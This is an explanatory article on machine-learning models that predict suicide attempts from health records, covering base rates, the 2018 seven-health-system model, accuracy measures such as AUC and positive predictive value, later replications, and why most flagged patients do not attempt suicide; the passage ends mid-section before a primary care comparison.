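# Predicting Suicide Attempts from Health Records with Machine Learning: Accuracy, Low Positive Predictive Value and the Ethics of Acting on a Flag

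## Suicide attempts, health records and the measures of accuracy

Since the 2010s, researchers have used patient information held by hospitals and insurers to build statistical models that estimate how likely a patient is to attempt or die by suicide within a set period, often 90 days. Health systems that use these models score each patient, often after an outpatient visit, and flag those with the highest scores so that a clinician can follow up. The models rank patients by risk fairly well, but most of the people they flag do not attempt suicide, because attempts are rare. Researchers and clinicians disagree about whether a hospital should act on such a flag.

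### How common suicide and suicide attempts are

In the United States 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024, or 14.4 in every 100,000, according to CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*, a page of national statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 2025 figure is still provisional. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 48,789 deaths in the records that had arrived by 10 May 2026. By September the count had grown, and KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the year nearly 250 deaths above 2024. Either way the level barely moved. For England and Wales, ONS's *Suicides in England and Wales*, a bulletin from the Office for National Statistics, gives 6,162 deaths registered in 2025, or 11.3 per 100,000. (The British rate adjusts for the age of the population and the American one does not, so the two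 are only roughly comparable.)

Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths and much harder to count. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026) asks more than 60,000 people a year whether they tried to kill themselves in the past 12 months. From the 2025 answers, it estimates that 2.3 million adults (0.9%) and 738,000 adolescents aged 12 to 17 (2.9%) had done so. About 60 people attempted suicide for every person who died. The true number of attempts may well be higher, since the survey leaves out people in jails and mental health institutions and people with no fixed address (SAMHSA, *2025 Companion Infographic Report*, 2026).

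Prediction models almost never use this kind of count. They use diagnosis codes, which measure something different. *Suicide*, a page from the National Institute of Mental Health, defines a suicide attempt as an act with some intent to die, whether or not it causes injury. A diagnosis code requires an injury that somebody treated and recorded, and it may not show whether the person intended to die.

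Roughly three million people report a suicide attempt in a year, while CDC counts 616,000 emergency department visits for self-harm injury. Among high school students in 2023, 9% reported an attempt in the previous year, and 2% reported one that caused an injury a doctor or nurse had to treat. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues cite these high school figures in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* when they warn that hospital data undercount attempts. A model that uses health records to identify attempts therefore predicts only those that end in a medical record. If it flags a patient who then makes an attempt that no clinician sees, the flag counts as a false alarm.

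### Why researchers turned to health records

Many people who die by suicide see a health professional not long before. *Health care utilisation two years prior to suicide in Sweden*, a study of the medical records of about 950 people, *Health care utilisation two years prior to suicide in Sweden*

 puts the share with some health care contact at 86% within the last year, 60% within the last four weeks and 36% within the last week. In the United States, Simon, Johnson and colleagues (the team behind the model described below) note that half of those who die by suicide had received a mental health diagnosis or treatment in the previous year.

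A doctor's visit is an opportunity to intervene but only sometimes a warning sign, because other people go to the doctor too. Another Swedish study, *Health care utilization among individuals who die by suicide*, compared people who died by suicide in the region of Skåne with the general population there. Over a year, 86% of those who died had contact with health care, against 69% of the general population. Over the last month, the figures were 53% and 20%, and for psychiatric care in that month, 24% and 1%. The kind of care and its timing separate the groups much better than contact alone, and health records contain both.

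A 2017 review by Joseph Franklin and colleagues covered 50 years of research on risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It found that these factors predicted later attempts and deaths hardly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that period. Most of the studies had tested factors one at a time, and the reviewers recommended a move to algorithms that combine many.

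*Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 752 statistical tests from 159 studies, with an average follow-up of 9.4 years. A companion review, *Biological risk factors for suicidal behaviors* (Chang, Franklin and colleagues, 2016), examined whether biological measures can predict suicidal behaviour, since earlier research had linked some of them to it but had left this unclear. It pooled only longitudinal analyses, which measure the factor first and record attempts and deaths later. Together, the reviews show that one fact about a person, measured once, is a weak predictor of suicidal behaviour over the next decade. They do not show that suicide is unpredictable, because they leave open how well many facts, updated at every visit, predict it over the next three months.

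Fitting a model with hundreds of variables to predict suicide takes data on a very large number of people. At the US suicide rate, a study that recruited 60,000 members of the public would record about nine suicide deaths in a year, which is far too few. Health systems already have records on millions of patients.

### From a record to a score, and from a score to a flag

Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, give a clear example of how the conversion works. They took nearly 20 million visits by about three million patients aged 13 or older in seven US health systems, all of them visits to a mental health clinic or primary care visits with a mental health diagnosis. For each visit they looked back up to five years and extracted:

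- age, sex, race, ethnicity, type of insurance, and the income and education level of the neighbourhood
- mental health, substance use and general medical diagnoses
- past suicide attempts and other injuries or poisonings
- psychiatric prescriptions that a pharmacy had dispensed
- emergency and inpatient mental health care
- answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form whose last question (item 9) asks about thoughts of death or self-harm

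Health records omit much of what drives a person towards suicide. Singichetti and colleagues name job and financial problems, the loss of relationships and violence among the risk factors for an attempt, but a record includes these only if a clinician noted them.

The researchers then turned the history into yes-or-no variables. Each category of diagnosis has three, which show whether it was recorded within 90 days, one year or five years. The windows overlap so that the model can give recent events more weight. A diagnosis from last month sets all three variables to yes, while one from three years ago sets only the five-year variable to yes. "Missing" is one of the possible values for item 9, so the model can also use a blank answer. Including the combinations of variables that the researchers added, there were 313 candidate predictors.

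A logistic regression then assigns each predictor a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the visit, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, every visit starts at −6, a past attempt adds 1.5, thoughts of self-harm nearly every day add 1.2, and recent emergency mental health care adds 0.8. A patient with none of these has a risk score of 0.25%. A patient with all three has z = −2.5 and a score of 7.6%.

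Simon and colleagues estimated the weights from the data using LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and so sets those of weak predictors to exactly zero, dropping them from the model. They then re-estimated the remaining weights, because the penalty also shrinks the useful ones. They did this on a random 65% of the visits and kept the other 35% for testing. Other teams replace the weighted sum with a random forest (an average over many decision trees) or a neural network, but these also produce one number per visit or patient.

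The model flags patients whose scores exceed a chosen threshold. A common choice is the 95th percentile, which flags the top 5% of scores, though there is no mathematical reason to use 5%. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will attempt suicide but also more of those who won't, and the clinic needs enough staff to call everyone flagged.

### The measures of accuracy

In an invented example, a model scores 10,000 visits and flags the 500 with the highest scores. Of the 10,000 visits, 50 are followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days.

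| | Attempt within 90 days | No attempt within 90 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,470 | 9,500 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.

Sensitivity is the share of attempts that the model had flagged, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Specificity is the share of visits without an attempt that the model had not flagged, here 9,470 of 9,950, or 95.2%. To calculate either measure, researchers group the visits by whether an attempt followed, then check which ones the model had flagged.

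A clinician who sees a flag needs to know how likely an attempt is. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged visits that are followed by an attempt. Here it is 20 of 500, or 4%, and the PPVs of real models are low too. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged visits with no attempt afterwards. Here it is 9,470 of 9,500, or 99.7%, which is only slightly higher than the 99.5% of all visits that had no attempt afterwards. The risk of an attempt is therefore about 0.3% after an unflagged visit, compared with 0.5% across all visits.

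For the same reason, accuracy, the percentage of all classifications that are correct, is useless for rare events. The model in the table classifies 20 + 9,470 visits correctly, so it is 94.9% accurate. A model that flags nobody classifies 9,950 visits correctly and scores higher, at 99.5%, despite missing every attempt.

The positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of an attempt. It equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.40 / 0.048, or about 8.3. The odds are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199, before the flag and 1 to 24 after it, which matches the 20 to 480 in the top row of the table.

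All of these figures depend on the threshold, except the AUC, which many papers call the c-statistic. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen visit followed by an attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen visit not followed by one. The table allows 50 × 9,950 = 497,500 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.85 would rank 85% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a clinic cannot use it to work out how many of its 500 flagged patients are in danger.

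The AUC also does not measure calibration, meaning whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Attempts followed 20 of the 500 flagged visits, so if the average score for those visits was 4%, the model is well calibrated for that group. If the average score was 12%, the model overstates the risk threefold. Dividing every score by three would fix that without changing the AUC, because the order of the scores would stay the same.

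### Which outcome, counted how, over how long

The same accuracy measure can mean different things in two studies, partly because studies define the outcome differently. Simon and colleagues found 24,133 probable suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit, and 1,240 suicide deaths. They counted injuries and poisonings coded as self-harm and also those coded as of undetermined intent, which raised the number of attempts by about a quarter. They identified deaths from state death records. Because there was about one death for every 19 attempts, a model that is equally good at predicting both will still have a much lower PPV for deaths. Some studies combine attempts and deaths into a single outcome.

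The population matters at least as much. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, took these one-year base rates from earlier research:

| Population | Outcome | Share within one year |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Suicide | 0.01% |
| After discharge from a psychiatric hospital | Suicide | 0.5% |
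| General population | Self-harm | 1.5% |
| After discharge from treatment for self-harm | Suicide | 2.0% |
| After discharge from a psychiatric hospital | Self-harm | 6.5% |
| After discharge from treatment for self-harm | Self-harm | 16% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 1,600.

Simon and colleagues scored visits rather than patients, and counted any attempt in the 90 days after each visit, even if the patient came back in between. Someone who has eight appointments in the 90 days before an attempt therefore contributes eight visits followed by an attempt. This suits a clinic that wants a new score at every appointment, but a sensitivity of 40% means that the model flagged 40% of such visits, which may not be the same as 40% of the people who made an attempt. A random split of visits can also put the same patient in both the 65% used for training and the 35% used for testing,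 so the model is partly tested on patients whose other visits were used to train it.

Finally, PPV depends on how long patients are followed, because a longer window gives more time for an attempt to happen. The studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled had windows ranging from 30 days to more than a year. In the invented table, attempts followed 20 of the 500 flagged visits within 90 days, which gives a PPV of 4%. If attempts followed 45 of those visits over a full year, the PPV would be 9% with the same model and scores. Where a study reported several windows, Spittal and colleagues used the longest because it gives the most optimistic PPV.

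## Predicting attempts after outpatient visits: the large health-system studies

Researchers have tried to improve on the model that Simon and colleagues published in 2018 by using other kinds of data and far more elaborate algorithms, but they have gained very little. The 2018 study therefore remains a good guide to how well health records predict a suicide attempt after an ordinary clinic visit.

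### Seven health systems that are also insurers

The seven health systems were HealthPartners in Minnesota, Henry Ford in Michigan and five regions of Kaiser Permanente (Colorado, Hawaii, the Northwest, Southern California and Washington). Together they served about eight million members in nine states. Each system insures its members as well as treating them. If a member goes to an outside hospital after a suicide attempt, that hospital bills the insurer, and the diagnosis code on the bill puts the attempt into the data. A hospital that only treats patients might never learn of it. For the same reason, Simon and colleagues included only patients whom the health system insured, and they dropped the 0.3% of visits after which the patient left the plan within 90 days.

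The study included every eligible visit from January 2009 to June 2015, except at Henry Ford, where it started in December 2012 because that health system had just changed its electronic records. The 2,960,929 patients, whose average age was 46, made 10,275,853 visits to mental health specialists and 9,685,206 to primary care.

The researchers scored visits rather than people, so each of the 24,133 probable suicide attempts could count more than once. About 89,000 visits came within 90 days before an attempt, an average of 3.7 per attempt, and a patient with weekly visits influenced the results much more than a patient with one. An attempt followed within 90 days of 0.62% of mental health visits and 0.26% of primary care visits.

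Under ICD-9, the coding system American clinics used at the time, an injury got one code for the injury itself and was supposed to get another for its cause. Clinics in many parts of the country used cause codes inconsistently, so to identify suicide attempts, the researchers chose health systems that recorded these codes reliably.

The researchers had two reasons for counting injuries coded as "undetermined intent" as suicide attempts, even though some must have been accidents. When the health systems switched to ICD-10, which has more specific codes, the change in coding patterns indicated that most of these injuries had been self-harm. An earlier check against patients' records had also put the share of wrongly counted injuries at no more than 10–20%. When the researchers reran the analysis on definite self-harm alone, the predictions became only slightly more accurate.

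### How LASSO chose the predictors

The 313 candidate predictors were 149 yes-or-no variables and 164 combinations of them, such as a past suicide attempt combined with the patient's age. Diagnoses fell into 12 categories and psychiatric drugs into four. Drugs and emergency or inpatient care were recorded over overlapping time windows like those for diagnoses, except that the longest window covered any earlier time. Item 9 of the PHQ-9 accounted for 24 variables, which recorded how often the patient had answered it and their highest and most common answers over the previous 90, 183 and 365 days.

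Many of these variables overlap heavily or have nothing to do with suicide. An ordinary logistic regression would still give every one of them a weight, and some of those weights would reflect coincidences in the data used to build the model. LASSO avoids most of this by choosing the weights w that maximise

fit − λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₁₃|)

Here "fit" is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave a high probability to what happened. The number λ sets the size of the penalty on large weights.

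Suppose λ is 10, so the penalty grows by 10 per unit of weight. If raising a predictor's weight above zero would improve the fit at a rate of only 8 per unit, the weight stays at exactly zero and the predictor drops out of the model. If the rate starts at 25, the weight rises until the rate falls to 10.

The researchers used the training visits to choose λ. The usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, splits the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine, checks it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the check. They compared the candidate values of λ with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises each extra predictor.

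The example also shows why the surviving weights are too small. The weight stopped when the rate reached 10, although the fit would have kept improving until the rate reached zero. Simon and colleagues re-estimated the weights without the penalty using generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that accounts for similarities between visits by the same patient.

They built four models this way, predicting attempts and deaths separately after mental health visits and after primary care visits. The models for attempts kept 94 predictors for mental health visits and 102 for primary care visits. The models for deaths kept only 43 and 29, as expected with so few deaths to learn from, because a weak predictor then improves the fit too little to outweigh the penalty.

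### What the 2018 models achieved

Simon and colleagues tested the models on the 35% of visits they had set aside. For suicide attempts, the AUC was 0.851 after mental health visits and 0.853 after primary care visits. For suicide deaths, it was 0.861 and 0.833, with wider margins of error. The models did about as well on these visits as on the ones used to build them, apart from a slight drop for deaths after primary care visits.

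The choice of threshold makes a large difference to what a flag means. For mental health visits the results were:

| Visits flagged | Share of attempts captured | Flagged visits with an attempt within 90 days | Share of deaths captured | Flagged visits with a death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 23.1% | 0.62% |
| Top 5% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 48.1% | 0.26% |
| Top 10% | 58.3% | 3.6% | 64.3% | 0.17% |
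| Top 25% | 79.2% | 2.0% | 80.4% | 0.08% |
| Top 50% | 92.1% | 1.1% | 94.0% | 0.05% |

Of every 10,000 visits in the top 5%, about 540 were followed by an attempt and 26 by a suicide death. Flagging only the top 1% nearly doubles the PPV for attempts, but the model then misses five attempts in six. Even at that threshold, nine out of ten flagged visits were not followed by a recorded attempt.

In primary care, the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of attempts and 43% of deaths, similar to the shares in mental health clinics. The PPVs were about half as high, at 2.5% for attempts and 0.13% for deaths, because attempts and deaths are rarer among primary care patients.

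An attempt was roughly 100 times as likely after a mental health visit in the top 1% of predicted risk as after one in the bottom half. The models' predicted risks were also close to the observed rates. In the top 0.5% of mental health visits, the average predicted risk was 13.0%, and an attempt followed 12.7% of visits. However, a fifth of the attempts came after visits in the lowest-scoring 75%, which no clinic would have flagged.

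Simon and colleagues proposed different responses at two levels of predicted risk. A risk above 5% would lead to a structured suicide risk assessment, which the health systems already recommended for patients with frequent thoughts of self-harm. A risk above 10% would lead to a personal safety plan.

### The strongest predictors

For attempts after a mental health visit, these predictors had some of the largest weights:

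- a depression diagnosis in the past five years
- a drug abuse diagnosis or an alcohol use disorder in the past five years
- an answer of "nearly every day" to item 9 in the past year
- a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year
- a benzodiazepine prescription (a type of sedative) in the past three months
- a suicide attempt in the past three months

The list for primary care was very similar. For deaths after a mental health visit, a suicide attempt in the past year had the largest weight, followed by a recent benzodiazepine prescription and recent emergency mental health care.

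The order of the predictors in the list is easy to misread. Walker, Shortreed and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* that 74% of mental health visits in the 2018 sample had a depression diagnosis in the previous five years. A predictor that applies to three-quarters of visits cannot pick out a small group at high risk, however large its weight. Only 2% of the visits had a suicide attempt in the past year. The list also makes a recent attempt look less important than it is, because it has separate entries for three overlapping time windows, and a patient who attempted suicide last month gets all three weights added together.

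The weights do not show what causes suicide attempts either. Simon and colleagues give the example of benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe to people already in distress, so the prescription is more likely a marker of risk than a cause. They also point out that most mental health clinicians would recognise every predictor on the list. They see the model's advantage as combining the judgements of many clinicians in the same way every time.

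Questionnaire answers were among the selected predictors even though patients had filled in the PHQ-9 at only 15% of visits. The researchers expected accuracy to rise as more clinics used the form, but the later studies do not support this.

### The limits that the researchers admitted

Simon and colleagues wrote that data on job loss, bereavement or the end of a relationship "would certainly improve accuracy of prediction".

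They also accepted that the records miss some attempts. If clinics miss them at random, the measured accuracy is too low, because some of the apparent false alarms were correct. But if clinics mostly miss attempts by people with low scores, who may see doctors less often and have no psychiatric history that would make a doctor suspicious, the model looks better than it is, because attempts it failed to predict are missing from the data. The researchers raise both possibilities, but the records are not enough to tell which is right.

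The largest gap is the people who never get a score. Between a third and a half of those who attempt or die by suicide have had no recent mental health treatment or diagnosis, and the study covered only visits that involved one or the other. So although the top 5% of mental health visits captured 48% of the deaths in the study, a programme built on these flags would reach something like a quarter to a third of all suicide deaths. (This is a rough estimate, since it mixes people with visits.)

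Simon and colleagues recommended that other health systems repeat the study before using the models widely, and published their code and the weights to make this possible.

### The earlier outpatient models

Two earlier models also scored outpatients, and in both, the top 5% of risk scores accounted for between a quarter and a third of the cases. That is well below the 43–48% in the 2018 study, but the figures are not fully comparable.

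Kessler and colleagues built one of these models for the US Army, in *Predicting suicides after outpatient mental health visits*. They studied non-deployed male soldiers. Between 2004 and 2009, 41.5% of the Army's suicides occurred among the 12% of soldiers who had seen a mental health specialist as outpatients. The team compared four kinds of algorithm and chose an elastic net, a close relative of LASSO, which needed only 10 to 14 predictors. The 15% of visits with the highest scores came before 45.6% of the suicide deaths, and according to Simon and colleagues the top 5% came before about a quarter. A model built on 2004–2007 data worked well for 2008–2009, but one built on 2008–2009 data worked less well for 2010–2012.

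The Army model and the 2018 model flagged visits with almost the same risk of suicide, although only the 2018 model captured nearly half of the deaths. In the five weeks after a visit in the Army model's top 5%, soldiers died by suicide at a rate of 1,047 per 100,000 person-years. In the 2018 study, 0.26% of the mental health visits in the top 5% were followed by a suicide within 90 days, a longer period than the Army figure covers, which is about 1,050 per 100,000 person-years.

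Barak-Corren and colleagues built the other model in 2017 from the records of about 1.7 million patients at two large academic health systems in Boston. The patients had at least three visits, with or without a psychiatric diagnosis. The model was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each item in the record by how much more common it is among patients with suicidal behaviour, then adds up the scores as if the items were independent. This assumption is crude, since a diagnosis of depression and a prescription for antidepressants are not independent. The AUC was 0.77. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the patients who did not attempt or die by suicide, the model flagged a third of those who did. Of all the patients it flagged, 6% attempted or died by suicide.

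That 6% is slightly higher than the 5.4% in the 2018 study, but the two figures cover very different periods. The Boston team followed patients for about five years on average, and the model typically flagged them three to four years in advance. A clinician can do much more with a 5.4% risk over the next 90 days.

Simon and colleagues suggested three reasons for their better results: more complete records, more predictors with more detailed timing, and the answers to item 9. Their network's later work allows a partial test of these explanations.

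### Which records the model needs

In *What health records data are required for accurate prediction of suicidal behavior?* (2019), members of the same research network rebuilt the models, adding data in stages. They started with only past insurance claims (bills showing diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays). Then they added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood characteristics, then past questionnaire answers, and finally what the clinician recorded on the day of the visit.

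For attempts after mental health visits, claims data alone gave an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.850 using all the data. Item 9 therefore explains little of the gap between the 2018 study and the earlier models, at least at the rate clinics used the questionnaire then. More complete records are a likelier explanation, because an insurer's claims cover care from every provider.

Data from the day of the visit mattered more in primary care. Predictions based on all data up to the day before the visit had an AUC of 0.838, and adding what the clinician recorded during the visit raised it to 0.853. One likely reason is that some primary care patients first mention a mental health problem at that visit, so their earlier records contain no sign of it.

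A mental health clinic could calculate its scores the night before from billing data and lose almost no accuracy. To get the most accurate scores, a primary care clinic has to calculate them before the patient leaves, which requires more capable software.

### Separate models for adolescents and for first appointments

Teenagers attempt suicide more often than adults and die by suicide less often. They also have shorter medical histories and a different mix of diagnoses, so a model built mostly on adults might well fail for them. Penfold, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths among adolescents following outpatient visits*, tested this on 1.4 million visits by 256,823 patients aged 13 to 17 in the same seven health systems. They compared three versions of the model:

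- the 2018 model, unchanged
- the 2018 model with the same predictors, but with weights estimated again from adolescents only
- a new model, with both predictors and weights chosen from adolescents only

For mental health visits, the AUCs were 0.796, 0.794 and 0.795, so the specialised models were no better. In primary care, the unchanged model scored 0.855 and the new one 0.842, a difference within the margin of error. The new models were much smaller, with 53 predictors for mental health visits and 29 for primary care, and ranked some predictors differently. Seven of the top 20 predictors in the new primary care model involved item 9.

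All three versions had lower AUCs for adolescents after mental health visits than the 2018 model's 0.851 for patients of all ages. Part of this drop is expected, because a model tested on all ages can raise its AUC by ranking high-risk age groups above low-risk ones, which it can't do when every patient is a teenager.

At the 95th-percentile threshold, the unchanged model identified 27% of the adolescents' attempts after mental health visits, compared with 44% for all ages. But its PPV was higher for the adolescents, at 7.2% compared with 5.4%. An attempt followed 1.4% of their mental health visits, more than twice the share for all ages, and a higher base rate raises the PPV even when the model ranks patients less well.

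Penfold and colleagues concluded that health systems can rely on the existing models to identify adolescents who need further evaluation. Their data clearly support the narrower claim that a separate model for adolescents would not do better. Whether a clinic can safely rely on a model that misses 73% of the attempts depends on what else it does to find the adolescents the model misses. The study could not examine deaths separately because only 17 of the adolescents died by suicide.

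First appointments are another special case, since a patient just starting treatment may have little psychiatric history on record. In *Validation of a Multivariable Model to Predict Suicide Attempt*, Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2024) applied a previously developed model to mental health intake appointments. The 10% of appointments with the highest scores included 48.8% of those followed by a suicide attempt. This is somewhat below the 58.3% for mental health visits in the 2018 study, but far above the 10% expected from random selection.

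### Simple and complex models

The 2018 model is basic by machine-learning standards. It adds up fewer than 100 weights and divides the past into three crude windows, so it may not distinguish a patient whose emergency visits have become more frequent each month from one who had a single emergency visit last week. An algorithm that could detect such patterns ought to do better, but in 2018 it was unclear how much better.

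Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, ran the comparison on nearly 26 million visits by 3.1 million people in the same seven health systems, from 2009 to September 2017. They created about 1,500 predictors describing the timing, frequency and rate of diagnoses, prescriptions, visits and questionnaire answers over the previous five years. With these they trained a logistic regression with LASSO, a random forest and an artificial neural network. They also built ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. The baseline was the 2018 model with its original predictors.

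For attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit, the results on the visits set aside for testing were:

| Model | AUC | Average predicted risk in the top 1% | Visits in the top 1% followed by an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 model | 0.848 | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Logistic regression, 1,500 predictors | 0.850 | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 11.6% | 11.3% |
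| Ensemble of the last three | 0.858 | 12.3% | 11.1% |

The ensemble ranked the visits best, gaining 0.010 over the 2018 model. Of every 1,000 visits in its top 1%, 111 came before an attempt, compared with 104 for the 2018 model. The gain in primary care was 0.008.

The complex models did have one advantage that the AUC does not measure. At the very top of the scale, the two logistic regressions overstated the risk by roughly half, while the random forest was almost exactly right, even though it had the lowest AUC of the five models. This matters if a clinic tells a patient or a doctor a specific risk, such as 15%, but not if it only flags the top 1%.

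Shortreed and colleagues thought detailed timing might help most over short periods, so they also predicted attempts within 30 days. The ensemble's AUC was 0.867, compared with 0.857 for the 2018 model, the same gain as before. For suicide deaths after mental health visits, the gain was slightly larger, from 0.823 to 0.837, but the margins of error overlapped. The random forest did clearly worse than the simple model, with an AUC of 0.794.

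The comparison may even slightly overstate the 2018 model's performance. The researchers could not identify which visits the model was trained on, so some of them may have been among the test visits. The effect is probably small, because the 2018 study found almost no difference in performance between training and test visits.

Several things may explain why so much extra complexity helps so little. Simon and colleagues argued in 2018 that random forests and similar methods have little to offer when every predictor is a yes-or-no variable, because there are no curves or cut-offs to discover. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the 2023 study used much richer variables. Shortreed and colleagues give more credit to the experts who carefully chose the original predictors. The records may also contain little more information about who will attempt suicide, whatever algorithm is used.

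A Swedish study they discuss gives some support to this last idea, and suggests that adding more facts about a patient's life might not help much either. Chen and colleagues predicted suicidal behaviour after mental health visits using family history of disease and data on the education, employment and criminal offences of patients and their parents, which are some of the social facts that American health records lack. Their best model for attempts within 90 days had an AUC of 0.882, against 0.858 for the American ensemble. Shortreed and colleagues call the difference minimal. It is larger than any gain from the complex algorithms, but much smaller than the word "certainly" in the 2018 paper might have led one to hope. Registers of jobs and convictions don't record recent events such as a break-up last week, so the Swedish result does not rule out that data on such events would help.

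Simpler models also have practical benefits. A hospital's programmers have to write and maintain code for every predictor, and recalculating thousands of complicated scores can slow down the record system while doctors are using it. The US Veterans Health Administration chose a simpler model with fewer predictors for its programme.

### Whether accuracy has improved since 2018

Accuracy in predicting suicide attempts has barely changed. The network's researchers have tested the 2018 model on newer visits twice, and in the second study they also built new models for comparison.

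Walker and colleagues used visits from 2014 to 2017 that had not been used to build the models. By then the clinics had moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes, and the share of visits with a recorded item 9 score had more than doubled. Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery*, covered about 13.1 million mental health visits from late 2015 to 2019 in four of the large health systems, which were introducing suicide prevention programmes during those years. An effective programme could make a model look worse, because some patients with high risk scores would get help and never make an attempt.

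| Study | Model | Visits tested | AUC, attempts after mental health visits | AUC, attempts after primary care visits | AUC, deaths after mental health visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, 2018 | 2018 model | 2009–2015 | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
| Walker and colleagues, 2021 | 2018 model | 2014–2017 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.806 |
| Shortreed and colleagues, 2023 | Ensemble | 2009–2017 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
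| Simon and colleagues, 2024 | 2018 model | 2015–2019 | 0.840–0.849 | not tested | not tested separately |

The same 2018 model had an AUC of 0.862 in one study and 0.840–0.849 in another that covered some of the same years. The studies differed in the health systems they included, the minimum age of patients (13 and 11), and whether they counted deaths together with attempts. Such differences change the AUC at least as much as replacing a simple regression with an ensemble does.

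The 2024 study also tested whether new models would outperform the old one. The researchers built a model for each calendar year from 2015 to 2019, with AUCs ranging from 0.790 to 0.853. None was meaningfully better than the old model, and sensitivity and PPV were similar. The new models selected much the same predictors, except that depression questionnaires appeared more often as clinics recorded them more often. Simon and colleagues had expected in 2018 that more questionnaire data would improve prediction, but the new models used these data without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

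The PPV has not risen either. Walker and colleagues used the 95th-percentile threshold from the 2018 study and found that an attempt followed 5.0% of flagged mental health visits, compared with 5.4% in the original study. Sensitivity rose from 44% to 48% for mental health visits and from 48% to 57% for primary care visits, but partly because the model flagged more visits. The researchers kept the old cut-off scores, and by 2014–2017 about 7% of primary care visits exceeded the score that had once marked the top 5%.

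The 2018 model predicted suicide deaths less accurately on newer data. The AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.806 after mental health visits and from 0.833 to 0.804 after primary care visits. The model also greatly overestimated risk for the highest-scoring group in primary care, predicting 0.50% when the actual risk was 0.13%. Mental health visits scoring above the 95th-percentile threshold accounted for 35% of all deaths that followed mental health visits, down from 48%. A death followed 14 in every 10,000 visits above that threshold, down from 26. These results are uncertain because they are based on only 356 deaths. Walker and colleagues suggest two plausible causes for the decline. The original models had few deaths to learn from, so they probably fitted some coincidences in the 2009–2015 data. Also, about a third of the predictors in the death models came from the PHQ-9, and the meaning of a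 recorded score may have changed as clinicians began using the questionnaire routinely.

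## Why most flagged patients do not attempt suicide

About 19 of every 20 mental health visits that the 2018 model flagged were not followed by a recorded suicide attempt, and later models did little better. This is mostly because visits without a later attempt outnumber visits followed by one by about 160 to 1, so even a model with a good detection rate and a small false positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

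### Bayes' rule in terms of odds

Let A stand for an attempt within 90 days of a visit, N for no attempt and F for a flag. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability of an attempt after a flag (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / P(F)

The probability of no attempt after a flag has the same form:

P(N | F) = P(F | N) × P(N) / P(F)

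Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F), the share of all visits that the model flags:

P(A | F) / P(N | F) = [P(F | A) / P(F | N)] × [P(A) / P(N)]

The left side is the odds of an attempt after a flag. P(F | A) is the sensitivity and P(F | N) is 1 − specificity, so the first bracket is the LR+. The second bracket is the odds before anyone has looked at the score. In words:

odds after a flag = base odds × LR+

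PPV equals the odds divided by 1 plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, give a PPV of 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%.

Only the positive likelihood ratio (LR+) measures what the model adds. The base odds depend on which patients the clinic scores, which outcome the researchers count and how long they follow the patients.

### 100,000 mental health visits

In Simon and colleagues' results for the top 5% of mental health visits by predicted risk, an attempt followed 5.4% of the flagged visits, and those 5.4% made up 43.7% of all visits followed by an attempt. Of 100,000 visits, the model would flag 5,000, and an attempt would follow 270 of them. The total number of visits followed by an attempt would be 270 / 0.437, or about 618.

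| | Attempt within 90 days | No attempt within 90 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 4,730 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 348 | 94,652 | 95,000 |
| Total | 618 | 99,382 | 100,000 |

Of every 100,000 visits, 618 are followed by a suicide attempt, which is odds of 1 to 161. The model flags 43.7% of these visits and 4.8% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 9.2 (the positive likelihood ratio). The odds after a flag are 1 to 17.5, so 5.4% of flagged visits are followed by an attempt (the positive predictive value).

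About 27 in 100,000 visits came before a suicide death, so the base odds are roughly 1 to 3,700. For these deaths, the same steps give 13 correct flags, 4,987 false alarms and 14 missed visits. A flag multiplies the odds by 9.6 (the LR+), which raises them to only 1 to 384.

Repeating the calculation for the two primary care models gives this comparison, all at the 95th-percentile threshold:

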